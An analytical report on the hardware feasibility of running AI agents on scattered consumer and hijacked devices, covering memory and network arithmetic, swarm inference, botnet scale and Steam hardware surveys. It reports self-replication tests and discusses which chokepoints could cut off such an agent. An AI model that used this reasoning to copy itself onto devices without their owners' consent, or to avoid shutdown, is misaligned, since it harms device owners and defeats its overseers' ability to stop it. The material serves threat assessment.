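# Running AI agents on scattered consumer and compromised devices

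## What an AI agent needs from a computer

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. Most agents run in data centers, on machines that a company owns and can switch off. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an agent that uses one could in principle run on gaming PCs, laptops, television boxes and home routers, either on a single device or on several pooled over the internet, with or without the owners' consent. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that small models may be months away from copying themselves between household devices, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. How realistic that is depends first on what hardware an agent needs. Researchers have measured those requirements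 fairly well, though almost always in data centers.

### The loop, the weights and the cache

A user's request goes to the model, which generates text that usually includes a call to a tool. The surrounding program runs the tool, appends the result to all the text so far, and sends the longer text back to the model. Each such pass is a step, and the loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of another tool call. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of this process from 43 developers who used two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in their daily work. On average, a request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls.

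Models read and write in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights, and the processor needs access to all the weights it uses. The storage a model needs is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) gives 352 GB for the open model BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which reduces the storage needed but somewhat lowers the model's quality.

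Running a trained model is called inference, and it has two phases. In the first, prefill, the machine processes the whole input at once. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens, so the limit is how fast the processor can calculate, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. In the second, decode, the machine writes the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For every token, it must fetch the weights again, and it uses them only once. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of chip designs, reports that arithmetic units sit idle in this phase while they wait for data. Decode speed therefore depends mainly on how quickly memory delivers the weights, and much less on the processor's advertised calculating power.

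The machine needs memory for more than the model's weights. For every token it reads, it also stores intermediate results, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. This key-value cache avoids rereading the whole text at every step, but it grows with the length of the text. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) calculates its size for the layout of Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (the units that produce the keys and values), and each head produces a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 GB. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, *PrefillOnly* (2025) gives a cache size of around 12 GB for the same length,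 about three-quarters of the 16 GB that the model's weights take at 16 bits.

Agents fill this cache quickly because every tool result stays in the text. Arya's team studied logs from Microsoft's office products and found that the median text grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth model call. With the 70-billion-parameter layout, the cache would grow from about 3 GB to 22 GB.

The cache also sits on the machine that computed it. Even inside Microsoft's data centers, the share of text that the model could read from the cache fell from 89% to 29% when the next call went to a different installation of the same model. The problem would be worse on scattered home machines. The text of a long session, about 100,000 tokens, is less than a megabyte, so any connection can carry it to a replacement machine. But the replacement has to prefill all of it before it can write another word.

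### Tokens per task, and a yardstick

The 4,265 sessions in Zhu and colleagues' logs contain 186.9 million generated tokens and 54.9 billion input tokens, an average of about 44,000 generated and 12.9 million input tokens per session. About 96% of the input was served from the cache. A few very large sessions raise the averages considerably. At the providers' rates, the output of the median session costs $0.16, while the mean is $1.09 and the 99th percentile is $16.90.

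Benchmark tasks are smaller. In *GABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing graphs (networks of linked items), the model DeepSeek-V4-pro read an average of 32,000 to 106,000 tokens per task and wrote about 6,000 to 18,000, depending on the kind of task. Such figures may be a minimum for real use, because, according to Zhu and colleagues, a benchmark task resembles a single request, while a real session includes many requests and its text keeps growing.

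Generating 100,000 tokens is a substantial task, a little over twice the average coding session. The table uses this amount to compare hardware, showing how long decode alone would take at three speeds.

| Work | 0.4 tokens a second | 5 tokens a second | 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median step of a coding agent (214 tokens) | 9 minutes | 43 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Light benchmark task (6,000 tokens) | 4.2 hours | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
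| Average coding session (44,000 tokens) | 31 hours | 2.4 hours | 15 minutes |
| Yardstick (100,000 tokens) | 69 hours | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |

The fast column is close to what developers get from commercial services. Zhu and colleagues measured medians of 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex, including waiting time. The slow column matches the 0.39 tokens a second that Anthropic got by running one model across fifteen cheap Android television boxes, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

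Decode speed sets an agent's pace on weak machines, although on fast hardware tools can take as much time as the model. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou et al., 2026) reports on ten agent applications over 4,641 requests, with about 14 model calls each. In five of the ten, tools took at least as much time as the model. In the coding logs, tools account for about 60% of the time a user waits for a response. Both results come from fast hardware, and the paper notes that the same application can look limited by the model when the model is slow and by its tools when they are slow. The average step in the coding logs writes about 520 tokens, spending 11.5 seconds on generation and 16.8 seconds on tools. At 5 tokens a second, generating those tokens takes a minute and three quarters. At 0.4 tokens a second it takes 22 minutes, and the tool time hardly matters.

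If anything, the yardstick overstates what weak machines can do. It leaves out prefill, and an average coding session puts about 550,000 tokens through prefill, more than twelve times what it writes. It also assumes that an agent on a home computer would need no more tokens than one in a data center, which is doubtful. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software bugs. The most expensive run at a given bug used on average about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and up to thirty times as many, but the extra spending did little to improve accuracy. Many of the expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, was the most expensive and least accurate of the eight, and it used about two million more tokens on the bugs that every model failed to fix than on those that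 every model fixed. Kimi-K2 is only one model, from an earlier generation, but an agent limited to whatever open model fits its hardware may well write more than 100,000 tokens to finish what a stronger one does in 50,000.

### Provider chokepoints

A provider chokepoint is a company, such as a cloud or GPU rental firm, that can cut off an agent by refusing service. The firm can decline to open an account without proof of identity, reject a payment, or later close the account and shut down the machines. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests of whether agents can copy and sustain themselves, found that models could start up rented cloud machines but struggled to pass "know your customer" identity checks. The best-performing model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is old by now, so the result is better evidence that these checks were an obstacle then than that they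 would stop agents today. Companies that sell access to a model are chokepoints too. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents that consist of a few text files and rely on a model hosted elsewhere. They are very easy to copy but depend more on outside resources. Governments can also order a company to cut off access. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts.

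An agent that carries its own weights and runs on machines nobody rented to it needs neither a model provider nor a cloud company. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, say of such an agent on household devices that "there's no centralized point to shut off". That is true, but a TV box still relies on an internet provider and runs a manufacturer's software, and its owner can unplug it. Each of these parties has less power over the agent than a model provider or cloud company would, and whether they can act together is a separate question.

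### Three arrangements, and two kinds of machine

The simplest way to run an agent outside a data center is to put a whole model on one machine. Inference then requires no network traffic, and a fault in one machine doesn't affect copies on other machines. However, the machine's memory limits the size of the model, which roughly limits how capable the agent can be.

Several machines can instead share one model, each holding some of its layers and passing its results to the next. This is usually called swarm inference when separately owned machines do it over a network. Borzunov and colleagues built the best-known such system, which runs on volunteers' graphics cards. Splitting lets the machines run a model too large for any one of them, but it adds a network delay to every token, and if any group of layers is missing, output stops until another machine takes over those layers.

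In the last arrangement, weak machines hold no model and send their queries to a stronger machine in the same population, perhaps a gaming PC among hundreds of routers. The weak machines need almost no memory, but anyone who finds and removes the stronger ones leaves the rest without a model. An experimental computer worm built by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues comes close to this arrangement. Some of the machines it compromises run an open-weight model, while others only extend its reach.

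Each arrangement can use machines that their owners volunteered or machines that somebody hijacked, and evidence about volunteered machines does not apply directly to hijacked ones. A volunteer installs the software on purpose, lets it use the graphics card, and may leave the computer on overnight. The operator of a botnet, a group of hijacked machines used together, has to work with whatever hardware is in them and share it with owners who may notice that their machines have become slow or hot. Speeds measured on volunteered machines are therefore best treated as an upper limit for hijacked machines of the same type. Botnets have the advantage in size. Kimwolf, which consisted mostly of Android television boxes, infected more than two million devices, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Volunteer networks are more exposed to legal action because they usually have known organizers, to whom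 a court or regulator can issue an order.

### Four tests

Whether any of these arrangements could carry a working agent comes down to four tests.

- **Does the model fit?** The memory has to hold the weights, the key-value cache and whatever the tools need. That last item is easy to forget: Chang and colleagues saw the working memory of a tool environment peak at 28 GB in a single session.
- **Is it fast enough?** The answer depends on the job. An agent that takes 69 hours over 100,000 tokens is useless to a person waiting for a reply, and might be quite adequate for work with no deadline.
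- **Does it stay up?** The slower the machine, the longer it has to remain available, so a low speed makes this test harder as well. A job of 33 minutes fits into an evening's use of a gaming PC. One of 69 hours runs through at least two nights.
- **Can someone cut it off?** The candidates are hosting firms, internet providers, manufacturers, device owners and the police. Each has to be able to find the machines before it can act.

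The evidence on these tests comes in several kinds, each with different weaknesses. Calculation from memory and bandwidth gives upper limits, so it can rule out an arrangement but cannot prove that one works. Hardware surveys count what people own, not how much of it is switched on, idle and reachable. Benchmarks measure real speed, but normally on a healthy machine for a few minutes. Chang and colleagues found that controlled runs miss things that only production logs reveal, such as sessions that hold memory for hours while they wait. Availability records cover months, but mostly for machines doing other work. Adversarial tests show what a dishonest participant can do to a shared model, but only with the attacks that the researchers thought to try. Laboratory demonstrations show that a step is possible in the laboratory, where conditions may be easier than in the real world. In Anthropic's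 copying test, for example, the target devices required no password, and the company calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. Field records, such as those of botnets that mine cryptocurrency, prove that criminals held large numbers of machines for long periods under heavy load, but the load was not a language model, and the records include only the botnets that somebody found. Detection and takedown records are also limited to networks that were found, and those networks had human operators who could be arrested.

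## Calculations: memory, bandwidth and latency

A few multiplications can rule out many ways of running an agent outside a data center. The only inputs are each machine's free memory, the speed of that memory, and the latency and bandwidth of the network between machines.

### What fits in memory

The weights of a model take up

weight memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger, because they also store a scaling factor for each group of weights. The key-value cache comes on top. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, gives its size as

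cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × values per head × tokens × bytes per value

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. The number of weights does not appear in this formula, and models of about the same size can differ a good deal. Of two models that Chen tested, Qwen-2.5-7B needs 56 KB of cache per token and Mistral-7B needs 128 KB.

Seven PCs with 6 GB free on each have 42 GB in all. The 70-billion-weight model takes 35 GB at 4 bits, which leaves 7 GB for the cache. With the layout of Llama-2-70B, each token takes 327,680 bytes of cache, so 7 GB holds about 21,000 tokens. The 68,000 tokens typical of a long session in Arya and colleagues' logs would need ten such PCs.

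### Decode speed on one machine

Since decode rereads the weights for every token, memory sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The bytes read for each token are the weights plus the cache for the text so far. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calculates a ceiling of about 19 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits (4 GB) and memory that delivers 77 GB/s. This is in the range people observe on current flagship phones. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates a ceiling of about 145 tokens a second for a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits on an A100, a data-center card with 2,039 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

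If it had enough memory to hold the 35 GB model, a PC with 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth would read the model in 0.117 seconds and generate 8.6 tokens a second. Reading a full 7 GB cache as well would lower that to 7.1 tokens a second.

Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid this limit because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and uses 10 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, the machine reads only 5 GB per token, which speeds up generation, but it still has to hold all 50 GB in memory because the next token may need different weights.

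Offloading keeps part of the model in slower memory or on disk and fetches it when needed, so the model fits but the slower link limits its speed. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) gives a best-case speed of 31.5 GB/s for the connection between a PC's main memory and its graphics card. At that speed, the 35 GB model takes 1.1 seconds per token.

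### Seven PCs in a row

Splitting a model by layers, as swarm inference usually does, is called pipeline parallelism. With only one text in progress the machines can't work at the same time, since each needs the output of the one before, and the first can't begin a new token until the last has finished the current one. The times therefore add up:

time per token = sum of each machine's read time + number of hops × delay per hop

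A hop is one message from one machine to another. Splitting the 35 GB model evenly puts 5 GB on each of the seven PCs, and each PC reads its share at 300 GB/s in about 17 ms. The seven reads take 0.117 seconds in total, as long as one such machine would need to read the whole model. Six hops carry the result down the chain, and a seventh returns the new token to the first PC. At 50 ms each, the seven hops take 0.35 seconds. The total is 0.47 seconds per token, or 2.1 tokens per second, so the yardstick of 100,000 generated tokens takes 13 hours.

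Three-quarters of the time is network delay, so faster machines barely help. It is much better to have fewer machines, or closer ones.

| Change to the example | Seconds per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Memory twice as fast | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 25 ms per hop | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| Four PCs with 12 GB free each | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| New token travels back through every PC | 0.72 | 1.4 |
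| One machine with enough memory, 300 GB/s | 0.12 | 8.6 |
| One machine with enough memory, 77 GB/s | 0.45 | 2.2 |

The last row shows a weakness of swarms, since a single computer with 42 GB free and memory no faster than a good phone's would match all seven PCs.

The calculation so far leaves out the size of the messages. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) computes the time for a hop as the delay plus the data divided by the link's bandwidth, and puts home connections at 20 to 500 Mbit/s. During decode, a 70-billion-weight model typically passes on only 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 KB at two bytes each. Even at 20 Mbit/s, sending that takes under 7 ms, so data transfer over the six forward hops adds about 0.04 seconds to each token.

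The return hop can be far slower if the software sends unnecessary data. The last machine produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which comes to about half a megabyte for Llama 3.1. In *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026) ran two PCs that could reach each other only through a relay server. Two users got a combined 2.8 tokens a second when all the scores were sent, and 22.9 when only the winning token and its probability were sent.

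### Why the machines can't share each layer

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across all the PCs. They read their shares of the weights simultaneously, which would cut the reading time from 0.117 seconds to 0.017. But each PC produces only a partial result, and the PCs have to combine these before any of them can continue. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) counts two such synchronizations per layer for every token generated.

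An 80-layer model needs 160 synchronizations per token, which add 8 seconds at 50 ms each, while the split saves only a tenth of a second. At that rate, the yardstick of 100,000 tokens would take more than nine days.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it counts only one network delay per synchronization. If the machines send their partial results to one machine, which adds them up and sends back the sum, the data crosses the network twice. *TPI-LLM* (2024), a system for weak devices that uses this star arrangement, identifies link latency as the main factor in communication time.

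For the seven PCs, tensor parallelism beats the pipeline only if a synchronization takes less than about 0.65 ms. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam measured a 6 ms round trip over office Wi-Fi and put a wired gigabit network at under 1 ms. So Wi-Fi is too slow, but the method might work between computers wired together in one room. Synchronization also slows models in data centers, despite their much faster links. According to *Ladder-residual* (2025), it can take 38% of the response time of a 70-billion-weight model on eight graphics cards inside one server, and scaling the method beyond that server is "practically infeasible".

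Fast enough links make generation much faster. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of theoretical limits, estimates that the best data-center systems can generate about 750 tokens a second per user with Llama-405B, which is almost six times as large as the example model. Machines scattered over the internet can use only the pipeline because their links are too slow.

### Long inputs

Prefill is where the size of messages matters. A text of 32,000 tokens is only about 130 KB, but the second PC in the chain can't use the text. It needs the first PC's output, which is 8,192 numbers for every token:

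32,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 524 MB per hop

On a 20 Mbit/s uplink this takes 210 seconds. If each PC waits until it has received everything before it starts work, the six forward hops take 21 minutes, and only then can the agent write its first word. (The cache for 32,000 tokens would also need 10.5 GB, so this input requires an eighth PC or a cache stored with fewer bits. The times below keep to seven.)

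Sending the input in chunks makes the transfer much faster because all the links can work at once. The model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so a PC can pass on the first thousand tokens while it works on the next thousand. With M chunks and six links, the transfer takes M + 5 chunk times instead of 6M. For 32 chunks of 1,000 tokens, each taking 6.6 seconds, the total is 37 × 6.6 seconds, or about four minutes. Smaller chunks bring the total closer to 210 seconds, but going below that requires less data or a faster link, since each PC still has to send all 524 MB through its own uplink. Borzunov and colleagues store the transmitted numbers in 8 bits, which halves the traffic with no noticeable loss of quality. A 500 Mbit/s uplink carries the full 524 MB in about 8 seconds.

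The arithmetic is less of a burden. *Human-Less LLM Serving* counts roughly two operations per weight for each token. By that count, 32,000 tokens would take each PC about half a minute if it sustains 20 trillion operations a second. Most of that work overlaps with the transfers.

Only new text needs prefill, as long as every PC keeps its part of the cache. Zhu and colleagues' average coding session has 550,000 prefill tokens. At 16 KB each, every PC has to upload 9 GB, which takes an hour at 20 Mbit/s with chunking. Writing the session's 44,000 tokens at 2.1 a second takes nearly six hours. Prefill therefore adds noticeably to the total time but takes less of it than writing does, provided that the software chunks the input and the PCs stay connected.

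### Many requests at once

In the seven-PC chain, each machine works for 17 ms and then waits 450 ms for its next turn. About 28 requests could circulate at the same time to fill that gap, together producing 60 tokens a second. Each request would still get 2.1 tokens a second, because every token has to pass through the whole chain. Batching can raise total output further by letting a machine read its weights once for several requests. *Human-Less LLM Serving* illustrates the potential gain with an A100 that is limited to 145 tokens a second for one session but has enough computing power for roughly 10,000.

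The headline speeds of distributed systems are often totals across simultaneous requests. Chen and colleagues report 67 tokens a second for a 30-billion-weight model on three gaming cards with 20 Mbit/s links, but this was for a batch of 32 requests, so each request got about 2.1 tokens a second. Extra users can also slow each other down. When Berenbaum and Venkatachalam went from two users to three on a chain of three PCs, the total rose from 51 to 65 tokens a second, but each user's share fell from about 25 to 22.

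Agents also reach the memory limit sooner than ordinary chat. The 7 GB left over in the example has to hold the cache for every request in progress. Split among 28 requests, that is about 760 tokens each, too few for an agent. Two agents with 10,000 tokens each fill the 7 GB.

How useful total output is depends on the work. An agent fixing a bug has to see the result of each step before it can choose the next, so running 27 other agents on the same machines doesn't speed it up. Processing a large set of documents is easy to divide among agents, and Chen and colleagues intend their system for offline jobs like this.

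### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding can reduce the network delay per token in a pipeline by producing several tokens in one trip through the machines. A method that needs little compute, usually a much smaller "draft" model, predicts the next several tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps those before the first wrong one. This pass takes little longer than producing a single token, because the large model reads its weights once either way. If the large model always picks its most likely token, the text is the same as it would have produced alone.

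*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) tested a variant called lookahead decoding over a real internet connection in February 2026. Lookahead decoding needs no draft model. It collects short sequences of tokens from the model's own discarded guesses and tries them again later. In the test, a gaming card at home held the first two and last two layers of Mistral 7B, and a rented A100 held the rest. A round trip took about 80 ms, and the network accounted for 64% of the time per token.

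Speed rose only from 8.3 to at most 9.3 tokens a second, with each round trip yielding 1.2 to 1.3 tokens on average. Code gained the most, running at 1.27 times the normal speed, and at 1.30 times on a 12-billion-weight model. Creative text gained nothing on the smaller model and lost 9% on the larger one, because checking guesses takes time. Cunningham puts the break-even point at 1.15 to 1.20 tokens per round trip. These figures are rough, since they come from eight prompts of 100 tokens each. Agents that write code would see the larger gains. *WANSpec* (2026), from the same month, instead moves part of the drafting to a distant machine, and both sides do some redundant work when a wrong guess looks likely.

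A proper draft model does much better. On Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's chain of three PCs, with a simulated delay of 50 ms per hop, guessing ten tokens at a time raised the speed of an 8-billion-weight model from 4.8 to 16 tokens a second. At 100 ms, the speed rose from 2.8 to 11.3. Each correct guess saves more time when the delay is longer. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 2.6 times, but on servers with 100 Gbit/s links, so this is weak evidence about home connections.

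In Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's test, about half of the ten guesses were right, so each trip yielded about 6.25 tokens. A trip through the seven PCs would take 0.9 seconds at 20 Mbit/s, because each hop would now carry eleven tokens' worth of data. With the same yield per trip, the agent would write close to 7 tokens a second, more than three times the original speed. The first PC would need some memory for the draft model.

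The extra data is what makes speculation and batching compete. Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth at which speculation breaks even. Leaving out the draft model's own time, and assuming that a check takes no longer than a normal token, their formula becomes

bandwidth needed = requests × bytes per token × (tokens sent − tokens gained) ÷ ((tokens gained − 1) × (delay + read time))

For one agent on the seven PCs, speculation needs about 2 Mbit/s, which almost any connection has. For a batch of 32, it needs nearly 60 Mbit/s. Chen and colleagues' system, which used batches of 32 and larger sets of guesses, switched speculation off at 500 Mbit/s and below. An operator therefore has to choose between one faster agent and many slow ones.

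### What the formulas leave out

No machine reaches its full memory bandwidth. Chen timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four data-center cards. The slowest, an L4 with the same 300 GB/s as the PCs in the example, reached 81% of the calculated limit with a short text and 35% with 16,384 tokens. The fastest, an H100, reached 27%, largely because starting each small operation takes a fixed time regardless of memory speed.

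The speedup from quantization is even less dependable. Storing weights in 4 bits should make decode about four times as fast as 16 bits. On the L4, one software package came close, taking 17 ms per token against 62 ms at 16 bits, or about 3.6 times as fast. Two other common packages took 45 and 59 ms, so they saved the memory but lost most of the speedup. With software as inefficient as the slowest package, the seven PCs would drop to about 1.1 tokens a second.

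Measurements by Borzunov and colleagues allow separate checks of the network and memory halves of the pipeline formula. They ran Llama 2 70B at 4 bits on three servers with T4 cards, which also have roughly 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth. A token took 0.44 seconds with almost no network delay and 0.64 seconds with a round trip of 100 ms. The extra 0.20 seconds matches the formula's prediction for four one-way hops of 50 ms. For reading memory, the formula predicts 0.12 seconds, but the measured 0.44 seconds is almost four times that. Their software used the same 4-bit format as the slowest package in Chen's test, which probably explains much of the gap.

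The delay is hard to predict because it depends more on the route than on the distance. Cunningham rented the same type of card in Texas from two companies. One allowed direct connections, and round trips took 80 to 100 ms and the output was 11 to 17 tokens a second. The other sent all traffic through proxy servers in Virginia, which raised round trips to 200 to 400 ms and cut the output to 1.2 tokens a second. Home machines are often behind routers that block incoming connections, so they may need a relay too. At 150 ms per hop, the seven PCs would write 0.9 tokens a second. Delay slows large messages more than small ones because TCP, which carries most such traffic, starts slowly and speeds up only as confirmations come back.

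The formulas also assume that seven PCs stay on, do nothing else and return correct results. Everything they omit makes the agent slower.

### The size of frontier models

The arithmetic supports the objection that the most capable models are far too large for any such machine. Llama-405B, which is no longer near the frontier, needs about 203 GB at 4 bits, so it would take at least 34 of the example's PCs and 2.4 seconds per token. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 GB. If it has 80 layers, each layer takes 6.25 GB and no longer fits on one PC with 6 GB free, so the machines would have to split individual layers and again lose time to synchronization. Gaming PCs with 24 GB free could hold three layers each, but a chain of 27 of them would spend 1.35 seconds per token on network delay alone. Most developers of frontier models also don't release the weights, so somebody would have to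 steal them first.

The usual reply is that an agent needs only a good enough model, and that small models keep improving. Calculations can't establish how fast they improve, but they do show that small models need less memory and run faster. One of the seven PCs could hold a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits and still have room for about 15,000 tokens of text. With no network involved, it could generate at most 50 to 75 tokens a second, more than twenty times what all seven PCs together achieve with the larger model.

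The strength of the objection depends largely on the agent's task. It is weak for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as getting into a device that still has its factory password, because a small model that can do them now will still be able to do them later. It is strong when the agent faces defenders who use frontier models, because their models improve too and the gap in size continues to matter.

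## Hardware surveys: what consumer machines offer

The seven PCs in the calculations each had 6 GB of free memory. That is roughly what remains on an 8 GB graphics card with a desktop and a browser open, and 8 GB is the most common size among PC gamers. The best-known evidence on card sizes is Valve's monthly hardware survey of users of its game store, Steam. In November 2026, 35.01% of the surveyed machines had 8 GB of graphics memory, 20.81% had 12 GB, 17.07% had 16 GB and 2.32% had 24 GB, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026). The remaining quarter had other sizes, probably mostly smaller ones.

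### Who answers the survey

Steam's hardware survey is opt-in (Valve, 2010) and excludes people who don't use Steam. Tom's Hardware's *32GB dethrones 16GB as top RAM capacity in gaming rigs* (2026) calls the survey "far from scientific" and warns that it may not reflect the wider PC market. The survey probably overstates what most households have, since a PC bought for games tends to have a better graphics card than an office laptop. It may understate the number of high-end machines, because it misses many workstations and Macs bought for video editing or programming.

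The mix of respondents also changes from month to month, so a change of a few points between two months means little. In September 2026 the share of machines with 32 GB of main memory rose by 4.77 points, and in October it fell by 5.16. Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) attributes the swing to Chinese-language users, whose share rose by 7.42 points and then dropped by 9.41. Club386's *Valve’s latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack* (2026) reports that the share of users with Simplified Chinese as their language jumped by more than 30 points in February alone, when main memory and disk sizes also appeared to grow sharply.

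### Why the shares for graphics memory jumped

Some changes in 2026 are too large for even this to explain. In the table below, the figures for 2021 and 2025 come from Club386's *Most Steam users switched to an 8GB GPU this month* (2025), and those for July 2026 come from tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). The October figures are calculated from the monthly changes that IT之家 lists.

| Survey month | 8 GB | 12 GB | 16 GB |
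|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 23.4% | 3.0% | not yet tracked |
| August 2025 | 35.0% | 19.3% | 6.8% |
| July 2026 | 25.3% | 12.9% | 25.9% |
| October 2026 | 26.9% | 12.9% | 26.4% |
| November 2026 | 35.0% | 20.8% | 17.1% |

Linear interpolation between the first two rows gives estimates of about 33% for 8 GB and 16% for 12 GB in November 2024. The trend up to August 2025 looks like ordinary upgrading. After that, the 16 GB share almost quadrupled in eleven months, then fell nine percentage points in one month.

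GRYOnline.pl's *Zmiana warty na Steamie. GeForce RTX 5070 wyprzedził kultowego RTX 3060* suggests that the November shift probably came from a change in how Valve categorizes graphics memory. This fits the numbers far better than IT之家's explanation that new mainstream cards are spreading quickly, which can't be the main cause. The most popular card, Nvidia's RTX 5070, gained only 0.12 points that month, and people do not replace 16 GB cards with 8 GB cards by the million. The respondents hadn't changed much either, since the share of Chinese-language users moved by less than a tenth of a point.

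Valve had already changed its method once that year. According to PC Gamer (2026), it fixed an error in how it read the memory of some graphics cards and began to report the graphics unit with the most memory on machines with more than one. Many laptops have both a separate graphics card and a weaker unit built into the processor, which borrows from main memory. A laptop with an 8 GB card could then have counted as a 16 GB machine if its built-in unit could borrow 16 GB. HotHardware suspects that borrowed memory inflated the July figure, and points out that the highest-ranked card available with 16 GB had a share of only 2.4% and also comes in an 8 GB version. TweakTown's *More PC gamers are using GPUs with 16GB of VRAM than 8GB* (2026) attributes the figure partly to better reporting of AMD's Radeon cards and to new Radeon models. Both explanations could be partly true.

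An agent can still use borrowed memory, but that memory doesn't add to the machine's total. The owner's other programs use it too, and it is normally slower than the memory on a graphics card. The November shares are therefore the better guide to what separate cards can hold, and the July shares are a high estimate.

### Unified memory and "AI PCs"

In unified-memory computers, the processor and graphics unit share one pool of memory, often made of fast chips, so these machines can hold models too large for any gaming card. Apple's current Macs all work this way. AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips and Nvidia's DGX Spark brought the design to small desktop computers with up to 128 GB of memory.

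Steam's hardware survey gives only a rough idea of how many people own a Mac with unified memory. Macs made up 2.25% of the surveyed machines in November 2026, and some of those are older models without unified memory. Tom's Hardware reports a peak of more than 38 million people on Steam at once. At the same share, about 860,000 of them would be using Macs. The real number of Macs must be much higher, because few people buy one to play games.

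The share of surveyed machines reporting 64 GB of graphics memory grew by half a percentage point in July, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026). No gaming card has that much, so most of these machines must be either unified-memory computers or ordinary PCs whose built-in graphics can borrow from a large main memory. The survey can't distinguish between the two, but an agent would run much more slowly on an ordinary PC, which reads its main memory at a fraction of the speed of a unified-memory computer.

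Manufacturers use the term "AI PC" for computers with a neural processing unit, a circuit that does a model's arithmetic with little power. This can help with prefill, which is limited by calculation. But decode depends on memory, and an AI PC with 16 GB can't hold a larger model than any other laptop with 16 GB. Shipments of AI PCs are therefore a poor measure of how many machines could run a capable agent, though almost all of them could run a small one.

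### The memory shortage of 2026

Main memory is more plentiful than graphics memory. In November 2026, 41.39% of the surveyed machines had 16 GB and 37.38% had 32 GB. But a worldwide shortage of memory chips has made upgrades expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops* puts the price of DDR5, the current standard type, at about $250 for 16 GB and $450 for 32 GB. At those prices, 64 GB would cost around $900, as much as many laptops. The article also reports that new gaming PCs often come with 16 GB.

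Manufacturers have responded by selling machines with less memory, and some have brought back laptops with 8 GB. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft had called 16 GB the practical starting point for gaming and recommended 32 GB for "no worries", but quietly deleted the advice after releasing Surface laptops with 8 GB. The shortage has also raised the prices of graphics cards, especially those with more than 8 GB. Nvidia has resumed selling the RTX 3060, a two-generation-old card with 12 GB, and tbreak says this helped the card return to the top of the July survey.

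Windows Central concludes from the October survey that gamers are updating their software but keeping their old hardware. If so, the number of machines with 24 GB or more will grow slowly while prices stay high. Forecasts differ on how long that will be. УНІАН's *Аналітика Steam визначила головну ігрову конфігурацію ПК наприкінці 2026 року* (2026) cites a forecast by the financial firm BNK that memory prices will fall sharply in mid-2027, while the memory maker SK hynix has spoken of 2030. Until prices fall, agents on consumer machines will improve mainly through better models of a given size, and only slightly through better hardware.

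### Which models fit on how many machines

A machine's memory has to hold the model's weights, the key-value cache and whatever its owner is running. The table below assumes 4 bits per weight and a text of 15,000 tokens. With the Llama layouts used earlier, the cache for that text takes about 2 GB on a model with 8 billion weights and 5 GB on one with 70 billion. For other models, the table assumes 2.5 GB for 14 billion weights, 3.5 GB for 30 billion and 5 GB for 120 billion. These are rough guesses because cache size depends on the model's layout. The table also reserves 2 GB of graphics memory for the owner's desktop and browser, or 8 GB of main memory if the model runs there.

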